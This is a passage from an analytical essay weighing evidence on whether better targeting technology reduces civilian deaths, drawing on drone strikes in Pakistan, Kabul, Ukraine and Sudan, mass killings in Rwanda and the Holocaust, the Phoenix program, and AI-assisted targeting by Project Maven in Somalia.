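New America's numbers don't show the same pattern. By its count, drones killed 0.13 civilians per strike in 2010, 0.89 in 2011, 0.10 in 2012 and 0.15 in 2013. The rate was about as low the year before the new standard as the year after it, and 2011 was the exception. Raman and colleagues preferred the Bureau's data because officials told them it was the most authoritative and because critics had found inconsistencies in the other two main trackers. Their choice is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on it.

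Equipment and intelligence were also improving. Bennett-Jones notes that drones could stay in the air longer and carried missiles with smaller explosions, and that the United States had spent heavily on mapping militant activity in the region. War on the Rocks attributes better identification of targets to more analysts and linguists and to more Reapers, the more capable successor to the Predator. It adds that precision was not enough, citing the strike at Datta Khel. Raman and colleagues argue that better technology could not protect civilians while the rules still tolerated their deaths. Gradual improvements would also not produce a sudden jump, if there was one.

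Obama's standard also applied in Yemen, which allows a partial check on its effect. Before the speech, at least 54 strikes there had killed 49 to 56 civilians, or about one per strike. Afterwards, 23 strikes killed 7 to 24, so the rate may have fallen by two thirds or not at all. Bennett-Jones suggests that American intelligence was worse in Yemen, or that the military, which had more control there, applied the rule less strictly than the CIA. Under either explanation, the announced rule did not by itself produce Pakistan's near-zero toll.

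Near certainty that no civilians were present also did not protect people the camera couldn't see. In January 2015 a CIA drone attacked a house in the Shawal region near the Afghan border, killing Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. Al-Qaeda was holding them hostage in the basement, where the drone's infrared camera could not pick up their body heat. The CIA did not know who was in the house, and the officials who approved the strike may have been nearly certain that no civilians were there. New America's table lists no civilian deaths for 2015.

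Other deaths may also be missing from the low totals of those years. All but three of the 25 strikes in 2014 hit houses, where women and children are most likely to be. The Bureau confirmed no civilian deaths, but it also identified a much smaller share of the victims than in the previous year. The rate had probably fallen a long way, though perhaps not quite to zero.

Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and coauthor of the study, wants the standard applied in declared war zones as well. He writes that counterterrorism strikes involve no trade-off between protecting civilians and national security. Raman and colleagues are more cautious about wars in which ground troops need air support. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal proposed a medal for "courageous restraint", but the initiative failed because it saved civilians while increasing American casualties. Drone crews can usually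 wait when they are hunting one man in Waziristan, but often can't when they are covering soldiers under fire.

A strike that kills only its target can still harm civilians in ways that casualty counts don't record. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, mobile phone data from Yemen show that American strikes caused many civilians to leave their homes even when no civilian had died. A resident of the Pakistan-Afghanistan border area told researchers that people avoided visiting each other because they could not tell who might be a target.

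### Drones and jets in Afghanistan

To learn whether watching targets helps protect civilians, researchers would want to compare drones with crewed aircraft attacking the same kinds of target. Afghanistan was the obvious place to do this because both flew there for years under the same command. But the Air Force published only monthly totals, without casualties, and called each attack a "precision strike" without naming the aircraft.

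Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian harm for American commanders, used classified records to conclude that drone strikes in Afghanistan harmed civilians more often than strikes by crewed aircraft. One explanation was that jet crews had received clear directives and practice in avoiding civilian harm, while drone crews had received less. If so, hours of video did not make up for weaker preparation. But the records remain unpublished, so nobody outside the government can check the size of the gap or whether drones had more difficult targets. CNA, where Lewis works, has also said that the available data from Pakistan and Afghanistan point to more civilian casualties than American officials acknowledged.

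Public figures allow only rough comparisons. By the American government's own numbers, its covert strikes, most of them by drones, killed about one civilian for every seven strikes. UN data for Afghanistan in 2014 show one civilian death for every 11 international air strikes, according to Common Dreams (2016). But conventional strikes often hit fighters in open country, while the CIA mostly hit houses. Since 2008, commanders in Afghanistan had banned drone strikes on buildings in all but the most urgent situations. The choice of targets alone could explain a gap of this size.

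A single attack can also reverse such a comparison. The Bureau found details of 185 American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015, fewer than half of the 411 that the Air Force reported, and counted 56 to 115 civilian deaths. At least 42 people died in October, when a crewed gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. That attack accounts for between a third and three quarters of the Bureau's count of civilian deaths for the year.

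### The white car in Kabul

The best-documented failure of prolonged surveillance came in the last days of the American war in Afghanistan. On 26 August 2021 an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American commanders expected another attack, possibly a car bomb, and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla.

On 29 August drone crews spent about eight hours following a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. They watched him stop at a building they associated with the Islamic State, pick up and drop off colleagues, and load the car with containers, which held water. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, an American drone fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children (Wilke and Doutaghi 2023, *Legal technologies*).

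The Pentagon first described the strike as a success against a bomber and admitted the misidentification nearly three weeks later, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. The Air Force's inspector general found that the team had misread what they saw and shown confirmation bias, treating new information as support for what they already believed. The lack of high-resolution video also contributed. The inspector general found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time.

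A simple calculation shows why eight hours of watching did not correct the mistake. Evidence changes the odds that a suspicion is right according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the person is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing it if they are not)

Aid workers load containers and give colleagues lifts about as often as bombers do, so seeing someone do these things should barely change the odds that they are a bomber, however many times it happens. If a nervous analyst instead treats each sighting as three times as likely if the person is a bomber, a suspicion that starts at 1 chance in 20 rises to about 93 percent after five sightings. Longer observation would then make the analyst more confident but no more accurate.

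Surveillance helps when it reveals details that distinguish civilians from targets, such as children running to greet the driver. It helps much less when many innocent people behave like the target, which was also the weakness of signature strikes. It also helps only if someone is free to say that the evidence does not fit. Commanders in Kabul feared another massacre at the airport and believed they had little time.

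In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies uses the strike to argue that governments, not only individual commanders, have a legal duty to prevent such errors. The law requires an attack planner to take feasible precautions. A planner who relies on a poor video feed breaks this rule only if a reasonable commander would have found the picture too vague to act on. If the feed is poor because of bad supply management, everyone involved may have acted lawfully. Better cameras, and software that flags unexpected civilians, could have helped the military notice the children, but they would not have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

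### Short-range drones in Ukraine

American crews in Pakistan and Kabul were trying to avoid killing civilians, or at least had orders to. Small drones have given similar cameras to forces that don't always have that aim. In Ukraine, operators use live video to steer cheap quadcopters from several kilometers away, then drop a grenade on the target or fly the drone into it.

The UN's human rights monitors counted at least 226 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2024 and 577 in 2025, nearly a quarter of all the civilian deaths they verified that year. Ukraine's own drone use, by Molloy's figures, grew about twentyfold over the same period. If Russia's grew at anything like that rate, civilian deaths per drone fell steeply while total deaths from drones more than doubled. Nobody has published a reliable Russian figure, and many drones never reach any target, so the rate of deaths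 per drone is only a guess.

The clearest evidence of intent comes from Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro River from Russian positions. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians there and in nearby towns with drones for months. Operators hit people walking, cycling, driving or waiting for buses, and attacked ambulances. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of which Russian channels had posted. It put the death toll at almost 150 since July 2024 and classified the killings as crimes against humanity.

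These attacks are hard to explain as mistakes, because the operator could see a person in ordinary clothes with a shopping bag and often followed them before striking. The camera helped the operator find civilians to attack, though it could have been just as useful for sparing them. This supports the intent view more directly than anything in the Pakistani record, since restrained and unrestrained forces had the same ability to watch people.

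The Russian forces' aim explains why they attacked civilians, but the drones still mattered because they let operators single people out. Artillery could already kill people in Kherson at random, but it could not pursue one cyclist down a street. With a cheap drone, an operator who wanted to terrorize the city could attack one person at a time, and many residents left.

Ukraine has the same kinds of drones, and Russian officials accuse its forces of killing civilians with them in occupied territory and in Russia. The UN inquiry examined some of these allegations but could not reach a conclusion, because it had no access to the areas and Russia did not answer its questions. Nearly all the civilian deaths UN monitors verified in 2025 were in territory Ukraine controls. This probably reflects a real difference in conduct, since there is no documented Ukrainian campaign on the scale of Russia's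 in Kherson. But it also reflects where the monitors can work, so the verified deaths do not give a fair ratio between the two sides.

### Drones in Sudan and elsewhere

Poorer armies and militias can now afford drones. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use them far from the front lines. In December 2025, drones hit a kindergarten in the town of Kalogi, then struck again as people carried the wounded to a hospital. The World Health Organization reported more than 100 deaths, many of them children. Such repeat attacks, often called double-tap strikes, kill rescuers and discourage others from helping.

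*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, reviewed the wars in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these wars, and that forces were striking faster and at a wider range of targets, with less checking beforehand. According to the study, more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones.

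As with soldiers' deaths, a larger share for drones does not show that the total rose. McAvoy and colleagues also chose wars in which the council provides aid, so they would not have seen places where drones spared people. Their list of causes is more informative, and includes careless planning, overly broad definitions of a military target, heavy explosives in towns, sieges and the deliberate targeting of civilians. Most of these are older than drones, and a better camera can correct them only if the people using it want to.

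## Mass killing with little technology, and killing from lists

Russian operators in Kherson had cameras good enough to spare civilians, but used them to find civilians to kill. Other forces have killed far more people without cameras. The intent view holds that people who mean to kill can always manage it with what they have, so better targeting should make little difference to how many they kill. But if they often fail because they don't know who their intended victims are or where to find them, a good list would help them kill more people.

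### Why governments attack civilians

Alexander Downes's theory of desperate governments fits the American turn to fire raids in Korea, but he developed it to explain interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, he argues that states repeatedly attack civilians under two conditions. In a long war of attrition, a government becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers. A state that plans to annex territory may want to drive out the people who live there.

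Another reason the United States could avoid deliberately attacking civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War*, is that it quickly beat a much weaker enemy. He doubts that such restraint would survive a war against a stronger one. Guided weapons may have helped make those victories quick. If so, they also spared civilians by ending the wars before anyone became desperate, a benefit that harm per strike does not measure.

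Other statistical results cast doubt on the idea that institutions restrain armies. Downes found in *Restraint or Propellant* that democracies were more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and that they did not appear to kill fewer in more recent wars. Because democracies were the first to use guided weapons on a large scale, the lack of an apparent decline is also mild evidence against the protective view, though there have been few large wars to test it on. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2011) found no evidence in *Covenants Without the Sword* that signing the laws of war restrained states from attacking civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003.

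*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) is the main study of mass killing in wars against guerrillas. It examines 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and counts a mass killing when a side intentionally kills at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. It finds strong evidence that governments often choose mass killing as a strategy for defeating large guerrilla movements. Benjamin Valentino, quoted in Political Violence at Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), explains that they do so because guerrillas are hard to find, while the civilians who feed and shelter them are "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal".

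On this account, poor targeting contributes to mass killing because an army that can't find the fighters attacks the villages instead. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British burned farms and moved Boer families into camps to cut off guerrillas they could not catch. About 28,000 Boers, most of them children, died in the camps, and many thousands of Black Africans died in separate camps. Most died of disease. Downes uses this war in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* to challenge the common belief that indiscriminate violence always strengthens an insurgency. If such violence sometimes works, an army has a reason to use it even if it could find the guerrillas.

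Critics have questioned how much the guerrilla explanation accounts for. *Civilized Barbarism* objects that *Draining the Sea* pools colonial wars with civil and interstate wars and so misses what drives violence against colonized people. Scarinzi (2018) tested the leading theories on British campaigns during decolonization. In Malaya from 1948 to 1960, the British mixed coercion and persuasion differently in each phase, although they fought the same insurgency throughout. The presence of guerrillas therefore can't explain the changes by itself.

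These studies also can't show whether technology matters. *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) reports that quantitative research rarely treats military capacity as more than a control variable. Chae's own measure combines the number of soldiers, military spending and spending per soldier, so an army can score well on all three and still be unable to tell rebels from civilians.

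Chae's results are still the closest thing to a general test. They cover 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011, and the main outcome is whether the government deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a given year. It did so in about 35 percent of the cases. On average, capacity made no clear difference, but it had opposite effects for different governments. The table shows how the probability of such killings changes when a government's capacity is one standard deviation above the mean.

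| Government and opponent | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | +28 points |
| Halfway between dictatorship and democracy | +10 points |
| Full democracy | −9 points |
| Rebels from an ethnic group shut out of power | +16 points |
| Rebels from an ethnic group that shares power | −6 points |

Chae's explanation is that a stronger army serves whatever policy the government has, and that governments kill more readily when the victims can't punish them politically. This fits the intent view's emphasis on aims and institutions. But a dictatorship's strength makes a large difference in these data, which it wouldn't if killers always found a way whatever their means. The estimates don't show that better identification was responsible, because they are correlations and a larger army could kill more simply by having more soldiers and guns.

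### Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is the usual example of mass killing with simple weapons. Hutu extremists in the government, the army and the militias organized the murder of the Tutsi minority. Alison Des Forges, who led Human Rights Watch's investigation, estimated that at least 500,000 people died, and other estimates reach 800,000 or more. The killing lasted about 100 days, so an average of 5,000 to 8,000 people died each day. Even at the lower rate, as many people died in ten weeks as Allied bombing killed in Germany during the whole Second World War, by Richard Overy's estimate. Most of the killers used machetes, clubs and farm tools, although soldiers and police often began the attacks on crowded churches and schools with guns and grenades.

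The killers in the Rwandan genocide had poor weapons but good information about who was Tutsi. In the countryside, people knew which of their neighbors were Tutsi, and local officials kept population records. Among strangers, the killers relied on identity cards. Belgian colonial officials had introduced cards stating each person's ethnic group in the 1930s, and Rwanda's governments kept them after independence. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded the cards and killed people listed as Tutsi, as well as some who had no card or who looked Tutsi to them.

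Some of the organizers evidently thought lists would be useful. In January 1994 an informant told UN peacekeepers that he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and that his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. A 1993 peace agreement called for removing ethnicity from official documents, but the transitional government that was supposed to do this never took office.

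The Rwandan genocide shows that mass killing doesn't require accurate or powerful weapons. It is much weaker evidence that mass killing can be done without a way to identify victims. If identity cards had not listed ethnicity, neighbors would still have pointed out most of the victims in the villages, but more Tutsi might have passed as Hutu at roadblocks.

The killers also needed many helpers, and radio was one way to recruit them. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied RTLM, a station that urged Hutu to kill Tutsi. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare villages whose reception differed for reasons unrelated to local politics. He measured participation by prosecutions after the genocide. He estimates that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, or roughly 10 percent of the violence. The effect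 spread to villages without reception, and for militia violence this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

The study measures whether people could receive the station, not whether they listened. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* discusses the political scientist Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. The estimate is compatible with his argument, because comparing villages can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in a country at peace. Even if the estimate is taken at face value, other causes account for 90 percent of the violence. RTLM also helped with targeting in a crude way, since its announcers read out the names and hiding places of people they wanted dead.

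If 51,000 people were a tenth of the perpetrators, there were about half a million in all, or roughly one for every one or two victims. Killing by hand on this scale required a large part of the population to take part, willingly or by force. A government that cannot recruit so many people may be unable to kill in this way, so crude methods are limited by the number of willing killers rather than by their aim.

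### Siege and hunger

Starving people takes fewer killers and doesn't require identifying anyone. About six million people lived in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, when war broke out between the region's rulers and the Ethiopian government in November 2020. For much of the next two years the government and its allies kept out most food aid, fuel and medicine, and cut off banking, electricity and telephones. In 2022 a team at Ghent University in Belgium estimated that between 300,000 and 500,000 civilians had died, including 50,000 to 100,000 from direct killing and 150,000 to 200,000 from hunger, with most of the rest dying from the loss of medical care.

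The hunger estimate relies on assumed death rates because nobody could survey most of Tigray during the blockade. Even a death rate that is not extreme can produce a very large total. In a population of six million, one extra death a day for every 10,000 people makes 600 a day, or about 219,000 a year. Ethiopia's government denied using hunger as a weapon, but UN investigators concluded in September 2022 that there were reasonable grounds to believe it had.

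In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces besieged El Fasher for about 18 months before capturing it in October 2025. They built an earth wall around the city, and Yale University researchers tracked its construction in satellite images. People inside ate animal feed, and fighters attacked those who tried to cross the wall. The siege also trapped residents in the city before the massacres that followed its capture. The besiegers also had artillery and drones, but earth-moving machines and checkpoints were enough to keep food out.

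In a deliberate siege, hunger is a method of killing, yet most of the people who starve are counted as indirect deaths, a category that sounds like an unintended side effect of the fighting. A force could therefore cause very little civilian harm per strike while killing most of its victims by turning back trucks carrying food at roadblocks.

### Population registers in the Holocaust

The strongest evidence that lists are dangerous comes from occupied Western Europe, where most people did not help the Germans find Jews. Jewish death rates differed widely between comparable countries there (Griffioen and Zeller, *The Netherlands*).

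| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews at the start of the occupation | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Killed | 104,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Share killed | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Deportees arrested by ordinary local police | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

If the Dutch death rate had equaled the Belgian one, about 51,000 fewer people would have died. Many historians partly blame Dutch record keeping. Dutch towns had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 each resident had an individual card that officials updated after every move. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Almost everyone did, partly because they assumed the authorities could find the information anyway. Clerks put a metal clip on the cards of people classed as fully Jewish. The head of the national registry, Jacob Lentz, rented a punch-card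 machine to count the forms.

According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational website, identity cards stamped with a "J" made escape very difficult, and registration in Belgium was far less systematic. The historian Hans Blom gave great weight to the Dutch bureaucracy's thoroughness, including its nearly complete registers and hard-to-forge identity cards. Some scholars have gone further and called registration necessary for the deportations.

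Registering Jews was not necessary for killing most of them. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes 2009) compared 21 countries and territories under German occupation or influence. Where officials registered Jews before deporting them, the share killed ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in Kavala, in Greece. In three of the four places without registration, at least 90 percent were killed, while in the fourth, Denmark, more than 90 percent survived. Across the groups, death rates were higher where there was less registration, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

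In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, German units and their local helpers shot most of their victims near their homes. The killers found them without registers because Jews often lived close together, the Germans forced many into ghettos, and local police or residents pointed people out. Denmark had neither a register nor many people willing to help the Germans. When German soldiers raided the offices of the Jewish community in September 1943, its leaders had already moved the records to public archives. But the missing lists alone can't explain the survival rate of Denmark's Jews, because there were only about 8,000 of them, nearly all in Copenhagen, a warning leaked out, and Sweden was a short boat trip away.

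Dutch towns provide a second test. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) reports work by Croes and Tammes that matched wartime registration lists against a memorial book of the dead. Every town had cooperated with registration, but survival varied from 20 percent in the province of Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland, where only 174 Jews were on the lists. It was 25 percent in Amsterdam and 52 percent in Enschede. Croes concludes that nearly complete registration can't explain the low Dutch survival rate and points instead to how hard the German security police and their Dutch allies hunted people in hiding. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties.

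The variation between towns shows that registration did not doom everyone. Registration was the same in every town, so it can't explain why one had a higher death rate than another, but it may have raised the rate in all of them. The hunt for people in hiding accounts directly for only a small part of the deaths. Croes estimates that the police caught at least 12,000 people in hiding, about one in nine of the Dutch victims, though Griffioen and Zeller think that figure is somewhat too high. Most of the others went when summoned, or police took them from homes, labor camps and hospitals whose addresses they already had.

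Tammes himself describes how the lists helped the Germans. In 1942 towns sent updated addresses to the office that organized the deportations, and Amsterdam police used these addresses to take thousands of people from their homes at night. The Germans also used the statistics to check claims of mixed marriage. In 1941, 18,886 people classed as fully Jewish had stated that they were married to non-Jews, a status that later exempted many from deportation. The registry thought the number too high and the Germans ordered a new declaration, which only about 9,500 people had made by the end of November 1942. Tammes suggests that without the count, thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

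Evidence from Belgium again weakens the case that registers explain how many Jews were killed. Belgian towns had compiled separate registers of Jews by early 1941, and Antwerp hired 40 extra staff to keep its register current. About 65 percent of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37 percent in Brussels. Antwerp's better records may be one reason, but its police were also more willing to help with arrests. Tammes reports that Griffioen and Zeller treated registration and the card index of Jews as important factors in their 2008 dissertation. Their essay *The Netherlands*, however, explains the national differences without mentioning registers. It emphasizes that the German police controlled the Dutch deportations almost alone and used false promises of exemption to keep people from hiding, and that Dutch resistance networks formed too late. In Belgium, violent early raids drove many Jews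 into hiding.

Deception and registers probably worked together. A summons reaches a family only if the sender knows its address, and a family that believes it is exempt stays there. Registers were neither necessary nor sufficient for mass murder, but they probably made the Dutch deportations faster and more complete. It is unknown how many of the 51,000 extra deaths they account for.

Dutch officials could also refuse to let the Germans use the records. According to Wynia's Week's *Afrekening met de ‘Nederlandse paradox’ in de Holocaust*, the Germans wanted to use the population registers in December 1942 to call up Dutch men for work in Germany. Karel Frederiks, the senior official at the interior ministry, forbade it and threatened to resign. By then the deportations of Jews had been going on for half a year, and no registry official had protested against registering them. In April 1944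 British aircraft bombed the registry's building in The Hague and destroyed most of the original forms on which Jews had registered, but most of the people named on them had long been dead.

### Selective violence and the Phoenix program

The Germans wanted to find every Jew. Armies fighting guerrillas usually want most civilians to obey them, so they have a reason to choose their victims more carefully. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls violence selective when the killers choose victims for what they have individually done, and indiscriminate when they choose them for where they live or what group they belong to. Selective killing can deter civilians from helping the other side, but indiscriminate killing gives them little reason to cooperate, because obeying does not make them safer.

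Selective violence requires detailed information about individuals, which usually comes from neighbors who denounce them. People denounce others when they expect protection from revenge, so Kalyvas predicts most selective violence where one side has strong but incomplete control. In areas that neither side controls, informers are too frightened to talk. He tested this on villages in the Argolid, in southern Greece, during the civil conflict of the 1940s. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* he argues that armed groups resort to indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources, especially where they have little information, and that most eventually switch to selective violence. This is the best theoretical argument for the protective view, because groups that can get information more easily should switch sooner.

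The Phoenix program tried to target selectively across all of South Vietnam. From 1968 it coordinated dozens of police and intelligence efforts against civilian members and supporters of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. District and provincial offices entered suspects' details into a national computer database. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analyzed the records of 73,712 suspects, each with up to 45 pieces of information, and used clustering software to group the suspects by type.

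American officials reported that the Phoenix program had "neutralized" 81,740 people by 1972, meaning killed, captured or persuaded to change sides. About 26,000, or 32 percent, were killed. Critics called Phoenix an assassination program, which the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* flatly denies. Officials maintained that most of the dead were killed in ordinary military operations. If so, the database partly recorded people whom soldiers had killed for other reasons, and the total is weak evidence of how many deaths the lists caused. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* concludes that the program helped the war effort somewhat but did substantial political harm to the United States.

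The lists also did not replace cruder violence. The United States kept bombing the South Vietnamese countryside while Phoenix was running. Kalyvas and two colleagues later found that bombing hamlets tended to shift control toward the Viet Cong. The air force and the artillery had their own orders and did not stop, even though better information about individuals was available.

Killing can also be "selective" when the killers choose the wrong people. Suppose that 20 people in a district of 1,000 work for the insurgents, and that informers name 80 percent of them but also 5 percent of everyone else, out of error, spite or a wish to please the police. The list will name 16 people who work for the insurgents and 49 who don't, so about three quarters of the names will be wrong. Phoenix made this worse by setting quotas that rewarded local officials for adding names. The same arithmetic applies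 to any list drawn from a large population with few real targets, including lists that AI systems generate.

Kalyvas's argument also depends on the attacker wanting something from the survivors. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* makes an exception for wars in which no side seeks the cooperation of its rival's supposed supporters and visible identities already show whom to target. Rwanda and occupied Europe were closer to that exception than to the Argolid. The Dutch register listed names and addresses, precise enough for a counterinsurgent to single people out, but the Germans used it to murder people for belonging to a group. An attacker with that aim has no reason to become more selective as its information improves, and can use the better information to find people it would otherwise have missed.

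## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Dutch clerks took decades to build the registers that the Germans used, but software can now draw up a list of people or buildings to attack within days, using drone video, phone records and satellite images. The United States brought such software to Somalia in 2017, Israel used it in Gaza on a much larger scale from October 2023, and the United States used it against Iran in 2026. In all three cases, political leaders or commanders also loosened the rules for attacking, which makes the effects of the software harder to separate from the effects of the looser rules.

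### From video to a list of targets

Project Maven began with object detection. People label the vehicles, buildings and figures in a large collection of drone footage, and engineers train a neural network on it until the network's labels match theirs. The network then draws a box around each object it recognizes in new footage and attaches a label and a confidence score. People also choose the minimum score a detection needs to appear on screen. Lowering that minimum means the system misses fewer objects but produces more false alarms.

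The early models' detection accuracy was reportedly below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. These figures come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept.

Later systems do much more than label objects. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes the steps in a fictional scenario based on technologies that armies already use. Software compares satellite images of an enemy town and flags twelve places where something has changed, including a disused community center with trucks coming and going. The army then tracks every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text, and a translation program renders part of it as "launching soon". Telephone records link the phone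 to a man called Christo.

A second program scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, based on their calls, their social media contacts and the places where cameras have recorded them. The army using the program treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member, and Christo scores seven. An analyst who cannot read the local dialect has three minutes to review the evidence. A drone then films four people loading boxes at the center, the software classifies them as men of military age from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

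Programs that score people usually learn from records of known fighters. They find patterns that set the fighters apart from other people, then score everyone else by how well they fit those patterns. If the records include police officers or rescue workers, the programs will give high scores to more people in those jobs.

Every step in Christo's story depends on the one before. If the flagged site, the translation, the phone record and the score are each right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, all four will be right only about 66 percent of the time. Independent evidence can strengthen a case, as when an informant and an intercepted call point to the same person. But the analyst looked into Christo only because of the text message, so any later evidence that seemed to fit would have looked more convincing than it was.

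The last step is to match targets with weapons. The Maven Smart System can propose which aircraft or battery should attack which target, and officers approve or reject the proposal.

These systems mainly help a force find possible targets and handle more of them in a day, which are two of the four parts of targeting capacity. They don't make bombs more accurate. They can help identify objects by appearance, such as telling a truck from a rocket launcher, but they are much weaker at identifying who is in the truck.

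An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows the gap between detecting an object and judging whether it is a threat. While special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander judged it a threat and called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

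### Somalia

The Maven team trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where the United States had been attacking the Islamist group al-Shabaab for about a decade. In December 2017 the software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

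Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, and Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

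Direct deaths are the number of strikes times the harm per strike, so a 2.4-fold increase in strikes and a 1.3-fold increase in harm per strike together give the threefold rise in deaths. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the rise can be divided between them. The logarithm of the increase in strikes (2.39) is 0.87 and that of the increase in deaths (3.16) is 1.15, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 76 percent of the rise and the higher harm per strike for the other 24 percent. About 60 civilians would have died in the second period if only the number of strikes had changed, and about 33 if only harm per strike had changed.

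The rise in harm per strike may be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in the first period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the second. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in four. Harmful strikes also killed slightly fewer people on average in the second period, about 2.5 compared with 2.8. The figures therefore don't show that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous, but they also don't support the protective view, which predicts a fall in harm per strike.

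The increase in strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but the software is not the only possible cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama's near-certainty standard there, according to The Intercept (2019). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

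The timing suggests that the rules, more than Maven, explain the increase in strikes. By the US military's count, strikes in Somalia rose from about 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, and nearly all of the 2017 strikes came before Maven was in use. Strikes rose to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

Airwars' first period covers about 15 months under the strict rules and 9 under the loose ones. If strikes under the strict rules ran at the official 2016 rate of 1.2 a month, they account for about 18 of the period's 64 strikes, which leaves about 5.2 a month for the nine loose months before Maven. The rate after Maven was 6.4 a month, so on these assumptions most of the growth came before the software. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the military never declared, so the rate under the strict rules may have been higher. If it was two a month, the loose months before Maven would have averaged 3.8, and more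 of the growth after Maven would need an explanation other than the looser rules.

Yemen is a rough comparison, because Trump gave the military similar freedom in parts of that country in early 2017. American strikes there jumped to about 130 that year, then fell to 36 in 2018 although the rules stayed loose. This suggests that looser rules can raise the number of strikes quickly but don't keep it high if the military runs short of targets or turns its attention elsewhere. Strikes in Somalia kept rising for two years after 2017. Maven could explain that if it was finding new targets, but so could growth in the campaign against al-Shabaab.

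The years since then point more clearly to the orders as the explanation. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a count by the think tank New America of 124 American strikes in Somalia in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Strikes under Biden must therefore have averaged fewer than 31 a year, although the American military was using Maven more widely than in 2018 and 2019, when Airwars recorded about 77 a year. Trump had also withdrawn most American troops from Somalia just before Biden took office, which helped keep the number down. After Trump returned in 2025 and again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones, the number reached a record.

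In 2020 Airwars put the civilian death toll since 2007 at 71 to 139, while US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, admitted to two deaths, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' 2026 figures give a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so the group must have added cases or changed its criteria. If researchers looked harder at the later strikes, better reporting would explain some of the rise in recorded harm per strike.

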